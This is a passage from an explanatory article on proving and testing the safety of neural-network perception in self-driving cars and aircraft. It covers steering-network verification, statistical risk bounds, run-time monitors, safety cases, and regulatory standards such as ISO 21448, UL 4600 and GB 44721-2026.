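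| Highway, clear training | 5,152 | 0.91 ft | 1.32 ft, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, mixed training | 15,456 | 0.39 ft | 0.37 ft, proved | 0.85 ft, proved | 0.54 ft, proved |
| Arterial, clear training | 50,944 | 1.37 ft | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, mixed training | 101,888 | 1.30 ft | 1.95 ft, not proved | 1.00 ft, not proved | 2.19 ft, proved |

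The two verdicts agree in 10 of the 12 cases with fog, night or low sun. No network left its lane in a condition for which it had a proof. This is encouraging, but only five cases had a proof, and four of those were on the road where the team had fitted T.

### Why the verdicts differ

Both mismatches concern the arterial network with mixed training, which stayed in its lane in fog and at night but was not proved for either condition. Its average steering error stays within the tolerance if the strength of the fog or darkness is constant along the whole road, but if the strength may vary, the error reaches 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. The team found actual sequences of strengths that produce these errors, so loose bounds did not cause the failed proofs.

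How much they matter depends on whether a car could encounter such a sequence. Fog does come in patches, and this network had already used 1.95 of its 2.19 feet in uniform fog, so the failed verification may be a useful warning. The night sequence is much less realistic, because the light can change between day and night from one position to the next, a distance of about 14 metres. Limiting how much s can change between neighbouring positions would make the set more realistic, and the network might then pass.

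The arterial network with clear training left its lane and got no proof, so testing and proof appear to agree. But at full strength, its average error was only 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun. The worst errors occurred at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure was "between the test cases the whole time" and that checking the whole range of strengths revealed it.

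This doesn't follow, because the car left its lane at full strength, where the criterion predicted it would be safe. The car also left its lane in low sun on the highway when driven by the network with clear training, although that network's average error was within the tolerance at every constant strength. So in three of the five failed cases, the criterion missed the failure at the strength the team drove. Including other strengths led to the right verdict, but perhaps only because it made the test stricter. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths to see whether it would fail there. The team plans to do so and describes the evidence as preliminary.

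Averaging is one likely reason for the missed failures. Suppose fog changes the steering by 0.10, eight times the tolerance, at two neighbouring positions and nowhere else. The average over the lap is 0.0015, well within the limit. But the car takes 1.6 seconds to get from one position to the next, and would end up about four metres off course if nothing corrected the error. The arterial is at least 74% straight but has tighter bends than the highway, so errors in a few bends could easily have little effect on the average. When averaged, errors to the left and right also cancel each other out.

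The team had first used the worst single position instead of the average, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds of driving might be a better compromise, since it would ignore brief errors without hiding a bend that the network drives badly.

The criterion also allows fog alone to account for the full 2.19 feet, although this network was already as much as 1.37 feet off centre in clear conditions. The calculation uses fixed camera positions, but once a car starts to drift, its camera captures different images, and the network may steer even worse on those.

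Some of the arterial verdicts also depend heavily on T. The tolerance is proportional to 1/T², so lowering T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would bring the error of 1.01 in fog within tolerance. At 1.5 seconds, which the team cites as a typical reaction time for surprised drivers, the tolerance would be 52% higher, and the sequences that counted against the network with mixed training would be acceptable too. Ghalan and colleagues show that the highway verdicts stay the same over a wide range of T, but give no such range for the arterial.

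Finally, blending a clear picture with a foggy one makes distant objects look much clearer than they would in thin fog. Suppose thick fog lets through 81% of the light from an object 10 metres away and 12% from one 100 metres away. Fog half as dense lets through 90% and 35%. A half-and-half blend keeps about 90% of the near object's contrast, which is right, but 56% of the distant object's instead of 35%. Blending also misrepresents low sun, because it darkens the whole road gradually, whereas a real shadow has an edge that moves across the road.

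The team had earlier rejected a mathematical model of fog that matched the simulator's pictures fairly well, because the network reacted much more strongly to it than to the simulator's own fog. That gave them good reason to check whether the network reacts similarly to blends and to simulated fog of intermediate density, but they report no such comparison.

### Trying out the counterexamples

The ACAS X engineers ran the proof's counterexamples on the full system. Some exposed real faults in the table. Others showed that the proof was too strict about first advisories, which led to a better theorem. Zheng and colleagues recommend this kind of feedback between testing and verification.

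The team could run a similar experiment on the steering networks. At each step of a lap, the simulator could draw both the clear and the foggy picture and give the network a blend of the two, using the sequence of blend strengths that broke the limit. If the car stayed in its lane, the averaged criterion would be too strict for that sequence. If the car left its lane, the bound would have predicted a failure that did not occur in the original drives. The team would still have to test the car in simulated fog of varying density to see whether the result holds in more realistic weather.

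The existing drives have already shown that the criterion needs to be improved. Even if CROWN's bounds on the steering are correct, they guarantee that the car stays in its lane only if a small average error means a safe drive. Three of the failed cases contradict that assumption, and no further calculation on the same images would have revealed the problem.

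## How do proofs, tests and run-time monitors combine into one safety argument?

Any argument that combines several kinds of evidence depends on assumptions like the one about average steering errors. The table compares five kinds of guarantee that such an argument can use.

| Guarantee | Example | What it covers | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for all inputs in a set | 42 ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches from straight ahead | Every input in the set | The verifier is sound, the deployed network computes the same outputs as the verified one, and the property is the right one | An input lies outside the set, or rounding changes the output |
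| Proof under assumptions | The car stops in time if it misjudges the gap by at most 2 metres | Every state and behaviour that fits the assumptions | The assumptions hold on the road | The network overestimates the gap by 3 metres |
| Probability with a confidence level | At most 3 failures per 1,000 trials, with 95% confidence | Random draws from one mix of conditions | Later trials come from the same mix, and trials don't influence each other | It rains after tests on dry roads |
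| Coverage of a scenario list | Every pair of weather and road type occurs in some test | The scenarios on the list | The list includes the dangerous cases, and the simulator reproduces them | The car meets a utility pole in a situation that no scenario contains |
| Observed rate | 3 crashes with serious injury or death in 271 million miles | The miles already driven | Software, places and traffic stay similar | The company changes the software or enters a new city |

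An observed rate can be more useful than a proof. A passenger learns much more from a count of Waymo's crashes than from a proof that tiny changes to one photo don't affect a network's output, even though the proof is logically stronger.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A proof concerns a model, while passengers ride in a real car. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from one to the other as

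(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". For a car that brakes for an obstacle, m is the braking equations and x is the recorded perception errors. Together they satisfy the abstract guarantee Ĝ, the braking theorem. G is the practical guarantee that the real car w stops in time on tonight's road e. It follows only if the assumption A holds for u, the combination of model, data, car and road. One common assumption involves all four: tonight's images must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

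Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on controlling, verifying and monitoring machines that run on software. They found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, and labelled each assumption by subject. Of the labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Assumptions about perception were less common for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees. Papers that used neural networks rarely stated any assumptions about the network.

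Some of these papers probably had no camera to make assumptions about, so the low share doesn't prove that their authors left something out. Still, engineers can't test or monitor an assumption that nobody has written down. Li and colleagues do state theirs. Their safety proof holds as long as at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, and a short program can check this by counting missing measurements while the machine runs.

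They also found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states. The TaxiNet proof, for example, holds only for aircraft that start with a small heading error. They want researchers to state this limit openly, because an engineer who reuses the result may think it holds from any starting state.

### Adding up the risk

Harm can happen either after an assumption has failed or while all of them hold. The first case can't be more likely than the failure itself, so

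P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(harm while all assumptions hold)

For the braking car, the proof makes the second term zero in the model. Engineers can bound the first term by testing. Suppose they drive for 10,000 hours with instruments that measure the true gap, and the perception error never exceeds 2 metres. By the 3/n rule, they can claim with 95% confidence that the error exceeds 2 metres in at most about 3 of every 10,000 hours. The chance of harm is then at most about 0.0003 + 0 per hour.

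The aviation target is one failure in a billion hours. For comparison, US drivers have about one fatality per 3 million hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour.

The bound is pessimistic because it counts every failed assumption as an accident. Suppose the engineers use a simulator to stage 3,000 errors of more than 2 metres, and the car avoids the obstacle every time, perhaps because the next few frames correct the estimate. At most about one such error in 1,000 then leads to a crash, and the bound on harm drops to

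0.0003 · 0.001 = 0.0000003 per hour

or 3 in 10 million. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence. This is still 300 times the aviation target, but 10,000 hours of driving and 3,000 simulated errors are affordable, while a single test to show the same rate would take 10 million hours. The drawback is that the staged errors have to resemble real ones, and the 10,000 hours didn't produce a single real one to copy.

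The braking proof also assumes that the brakes deliver 6 metres per second squared, which they may not do on ice, and that the software reacts within half a second. If engineers check five assumptions in five separate tests of 10,000 hours each, the limits add up. For 95% confidence in all five together, each needs 99% confidence, which raises the individual limit from 3 to 4.6 in 10,000 and the total to 23 in 10,000. Checking all five at once in one long test avoids this.

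Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, conclude that existing methods can't deliver a provable guarantee for a learned component, and that engineers should aim for a statistical one. They define a network's error rate as

Σ O(x) · [1 if N(x) ≠ f(x), otherwise 0]

where O(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) is the right one. This is the same quantity as the "probability of failure on demand" in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. They want to work out how such error rates carry through to the whole system.

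Assessors can sometimes argue that a short, carefully specified program may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone could argue this for a neural network, because its failures are too easy to find. Even a low error rate per image can produce frequent errors. A network that processes ten images a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes 3.6 errors an hour.

### What a run-time monitor adds

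A run-time monitor checks during operation whether the stated assumptions still hold, and triggers a fallback when they don't. A failed assumption then does harm only if the monitor misses it or the fallback goes wrong:

P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption fails and the monitor misses it) + P(the fallback goes wrong) + P(harm while all assumptions hold)

If an assumption fails in 3 of 10,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of these failures in time, the first term drops to 3 in a million. To reach one in a billion, the monitor could miss only one failure in 300,000. Showing this would take about 900,000 staged failures without a miss.

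The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, is a well-known way to build such a system. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A decision module switches to a simple, verified backup controller before the machine reaches a state in which the backup could no longer keep it safe.

Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the decision module checks the gap every tenth of a second. In that time a faulty planner could at worst accelerate, say at 2 metres per second squared. The car would travel 1.5 metres and reach 15.2 metres per second. If the backup then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs

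15.2² / (2 · 6) ≈ 19.3 metres

to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The module therefore has to switch at a true gap of about 20.8 metres, or at a reading of 22.8 metres if the reading can be off by 2. The proof covers only the switch and the backup, so the planner can have billions of parameters and be completely wrong.

But the reading still comes from perception, so Simplex protects well against a bad planner and much less well against a missed obstacle.

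The fallback also has risks. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision, and a drone can't safely shut down in mid-air. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. Its designers had to consider hazards such as flying too close to the walls and, in the worst case, causing a fire or an explosion. Zheng and colleagues list milder fallbacks, such as restricting where the machine operates or asking a person to step in.

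### Detecting unfamiliar images

Since a monitor on the road has no access to the true gap, many monitors check instead whether the camera image resembles the training images. The simplest method raises an alarm when the network's own confidence is low. In work first released in 2017, Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tested this on a network trained on small photos. They set the threshold to give false alarms on 5% of familiar photos. The simple method then missed 34.7% of the photos from an unfamiliar collection. Their improved method, ODIN, which rescales the confidence and slightly alters each image, missed 4.3%.

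ODIN is good at detecting photos from a different collection, but these are easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a pedestrian in an unusual costume on an otherwise normal street. A network can also be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

In 2020, Andrea Stocco and colleagues presented SelfOracle, a run-time monitor for self-driving cars. It uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary road images. The network reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, and a rising error triggers an alarm. In a driving simulator, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures, such as crashes and leaving the road, up to six seconds in advance. Catching 77% of failures reduces the risk by a factor of about four, which is useful but far less than the factor of 300,000 in the aviation example.

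False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 1,800 false alarms an hour. If the monitor waits for five alarms in a row and the images are independent, the rate drops to about one false alarm in 90 hours. But neighbouring images look alike, so false alarms tend to cluster. Waiting also takes about half a second, during which the car travels 7.5 metres.

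### Shields that allow for several possible states

A monitor can also restrict what the machine may do instead of stopping it. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, built such a shield for an aircraft that taxis by camera. They start with a model in which the aircraft always knows its true state. For every state s and action a, they calculate σ(s, a), the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the aircraft takes action a and then steers as safely as possible for a fixed number of steps. The shield permits the action if

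σ(s, a) ≤ λ

where λ is a chosen limit. To allow for perception errors, they use conformal prediction to make the network return a set of possible states. This set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The aircraft may then take only the actions that the shield permits in every state in the set. If the aircraft could be in the centre or on the left, and the shield forbids a left turn on the left, it may go straight or turn right.

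When perception is perfect, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ

For 30 steps, this is 26% with λ = 0.01 and 3% with λ = 0.001. Earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available, which gives no overall limit because even the safest action may be dangerous. A fixed λ gives an overall limit but can leave the aircraft in a "stuck" state, where the shield permits no action. The theorem assumes this never happens. A stuck aircraft could hand over to a person, and engineers could count stuck states before deployment as a warning sign.

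The theorem doesn't extend to imperfect perception. Even a 5% chance of omitting the true state at each step adds up over a run, although many omissions would be harmless. The shield also influences where the aircraft goes, so the camera may capture different images from those used to set the 95% figure. Scarbro and colleagues therefore checked the shielded aircraft with a probabilistic model. In this model, the aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe state than with a shield that assumes perfect perception.

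### When the monitor has the same blind spot

If low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera, a monitor that uses the same camera can't detect her either. The image may look like an ordinary empty road, in which case checks for low confidence or poor image reconstruction won't flag it. Training the monitor and the perception network on the same recordings makes this worse, because both then lack examples of the same situations.

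Software engineers faced a similar problem when they tried to catch errors by comparing separately written programs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

One option is to use a different kind of sensor. Radar uses radio waves, so glare doesn't affect it. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. Joseph Sifakis told Yicai that no system relying on a single kind of sensing can guarantee safe perception, and he thinks companies that combine several do better.

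Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 10,000 and a radar misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle about once in 10 million. But if 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also blinds the radar, both miss about 1.1 obstacles in a million, eleven times as many. Heavy rain, dirt or a damaged bumper could affect both sensors. Engineers can measure each sensor's misses separately in tests of reasonable length, but measuring how often the misses coincide is much harder.

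A second sensor also doesn't help if the first one detected the object. Uber's car in Tempe detected the woman it hit, and Waymo's car in Phoenix detected the utility pole it hit, but their perception systems assessed them wrongly. A simple monitor that brakes for anything solid might have prevented both crashes, though it would still have to ignore steam and drifting leaves.

### Putting the argument on paper

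A safety case records how all this evidence fits together. For the claim "the car rarely hits a stationary obstacle", it might contain these parts:

- The braking rule works if the perceived gap is off by at most 2 metres. The evidence is a machine-checked proof.
- The brakes and the software are as strong and as fast as the proof assumes. The evidence is track tests and timing measurements.
- The perception error rarely exceeds 2 metres. The evidence is recorded drives and a simulator search for bad cases.
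- When the error is larger, a radar monitor usually triggers the brakes in time. The evidence is tests with staged errors.
- The list leaves out nothing important. The evidence is a hazard analysis and an outside review.

Farrell and colleagues describe a real project with a similar structure, an underwater robot that follows pipes and cables. Its developers broke the mission down in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links each claim to its supporting evidence. They verified the neural networks that interpret the sonar data, analysed parts of the closed loop, tested the system in simulation and added run-time monitors. During a mission, the robot can also recompute which states it could reach, to allow for currents.

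The last item on the list is the hardest to support, and people who want their product approved may not look hard for gaps. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that it missed serious dangers and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

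### What standards and regulators accept

In Tempe and Phoenix, the car's design wasn't good enough for the situation, even though no part of the car was broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of hazard, including gaps in the specification and sensors and algorithms that perform too poorly. Component faults fall under another standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 offers a general framework for the safety argument and guidance on design, verification and validation.

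ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning in general and doesn't cover deep neural networks in detail.

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case of vehicles that operate without human supervision. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), both the developer and an independent party assess whether a product conforms. The standard doesn't prescribe a technology. Its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, according to the scope given in ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022).

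The UN rules for driverless vehicles take a similar approach. According to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group that drafted them said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers must also show that their simulators and other test environments are credible, as UN News reports, and the cars must record safety-relevant data.

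China's first mandatory standard for self-driving cars, GB 44721-2026, covers Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where the car needs no such person within its operating conditions. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks: a review of the company's safety capability, an audit of its safety dossier, and third-party tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. China's industry ministry says the standard also introduces a uniform set of test scenarios, which makes it more specific than the UN rules.

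Sifakis, who advises a Chinese robotaxi company, prefers this to the US practice of letting manufacturers publish their own statistics. Third-party tests make it harder to hide a weakness. But the Chinese standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver, and a few hundred test scenarios can't establish that statistically. Evidence of that has to come mainly from the dossier and from experience on the road.

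In aviation, formal methods have come closer to official acceptance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "learning assurance" to mean evidence that the data, the training process and the resulting model are good enough for the intended use. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) asks applicants how they verified that a model is robust and performs well on new data. It also suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A proof checked by a separate program seems to be a natural example of such output.

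EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace studied formal methods for learning assurance in a joint project, ForMuLA, and published the report in April 2023. According to slides by Cofer (2023), the project proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for several key certification objectives. Its example was a network that estimates how long a component will last, a much easier case than a network that processes camera images, because the inputs are measurements with known meanings. EASA later commissioned a research project on approving machine learning, but none of its three use cases involves steering an aircraft by camera. They are drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and visual inspection for maintenance.

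EASA's guidance from March 2024 covers AI that assists people or acts under their oversight, but not advanced automation with little or no human intervention. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

Many of these documents are new or about to change:

| Document | Status in late 2026 |
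|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in June 2022; a second edition has been at the working-draft stage since 3 July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024; due for revision since 10 February 2026 |
| ULSE's UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 |
| UN rules for automated driving | Adopted on 24 June 2026 |
| GB 44721-2026 | Issued on 30 July 2026; mandatory from 1 July 2027 |
| EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed on 10 November 2025 |
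| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Proposed on 3 June 2026 |

The UN date comes from Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In November, China published draft guidance on testing end-to-end driving systems, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide its author compiled using several language models.

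### Can anyone prove that a physical system is safe?

Some researchers want proofs to do much more than support one part of a safety case. The physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that powerful AI should have to provably meet requirements set by people, and that no other approach guarantees control. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but a short, trustworthy program can check it. They also hope AI tools will extract what a neural network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

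*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes guaranteeing safety with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. The paper's co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, and Sanjit Seshia, who has written about how hard it is to specify perception.

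Andrew Dickson disagrees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof works with symbols and exact rules, but physics, chemistry and biology don't give us a complete set of such rules for the real world. Even if they did, a verifier would need accurate data on the starting conditions, which is very hard to get. Dickson points out that engineers have known about these limits for decades.

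Advocates can answer that a proof only needs a model that includes everything that might happen, not a complete model of the world. The ACAS X theorem contains almost no aerodynamics. It assumes a minimum vertical acceleration and covers any aircraft that achieves it.

This works well for brakes and aircraft but less well for people. Suppose a pedestrian stands one metre from a car's path and may step out at 2 metres per second. She could be in front of the car in half a second, when a car with a half-second reaction time would only be starting to brake. A car that allowed for this would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it. Responsibility-sensitive safety avoids the problem by assuming that people behave reasonably, which only observation can support.

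A world model can also use probabilities. It can then treat a pedestrian stepping out without looking as a rare event instead of a constant threat, so the car can drive at a normal speed. But the probabilities have to come from data, and, as with testing, there is too little data to guarantee at most one failure in a billion hours. Monitors can check parts of the model during operation, such as how well the brakes grip, but they can't warn of a pedestrian's decision before she makes it.

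Language models now write proofs that verify substantial pieces of software, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro on AI-written proofs. The evidence so far supports Dickson on perception, because the closed-loop proofs for systems with cameras depend on generated images, simple known scenes or error limits estimated from samples, and none covers an ordinary street.

Engineers can also change the surroundings to fit the model. In a factory, a robot arm can work behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when something interrupts one. If the arm stops within 0.3 seconds and a hand moves at no more than 2 metres per second, the curtain has to be at least 60 centimetres from the arm. The proof takes one line and involves no neural network. A household robot has to hand people cups and help them out of chairs, so a curtain can't be used to keep them apart.
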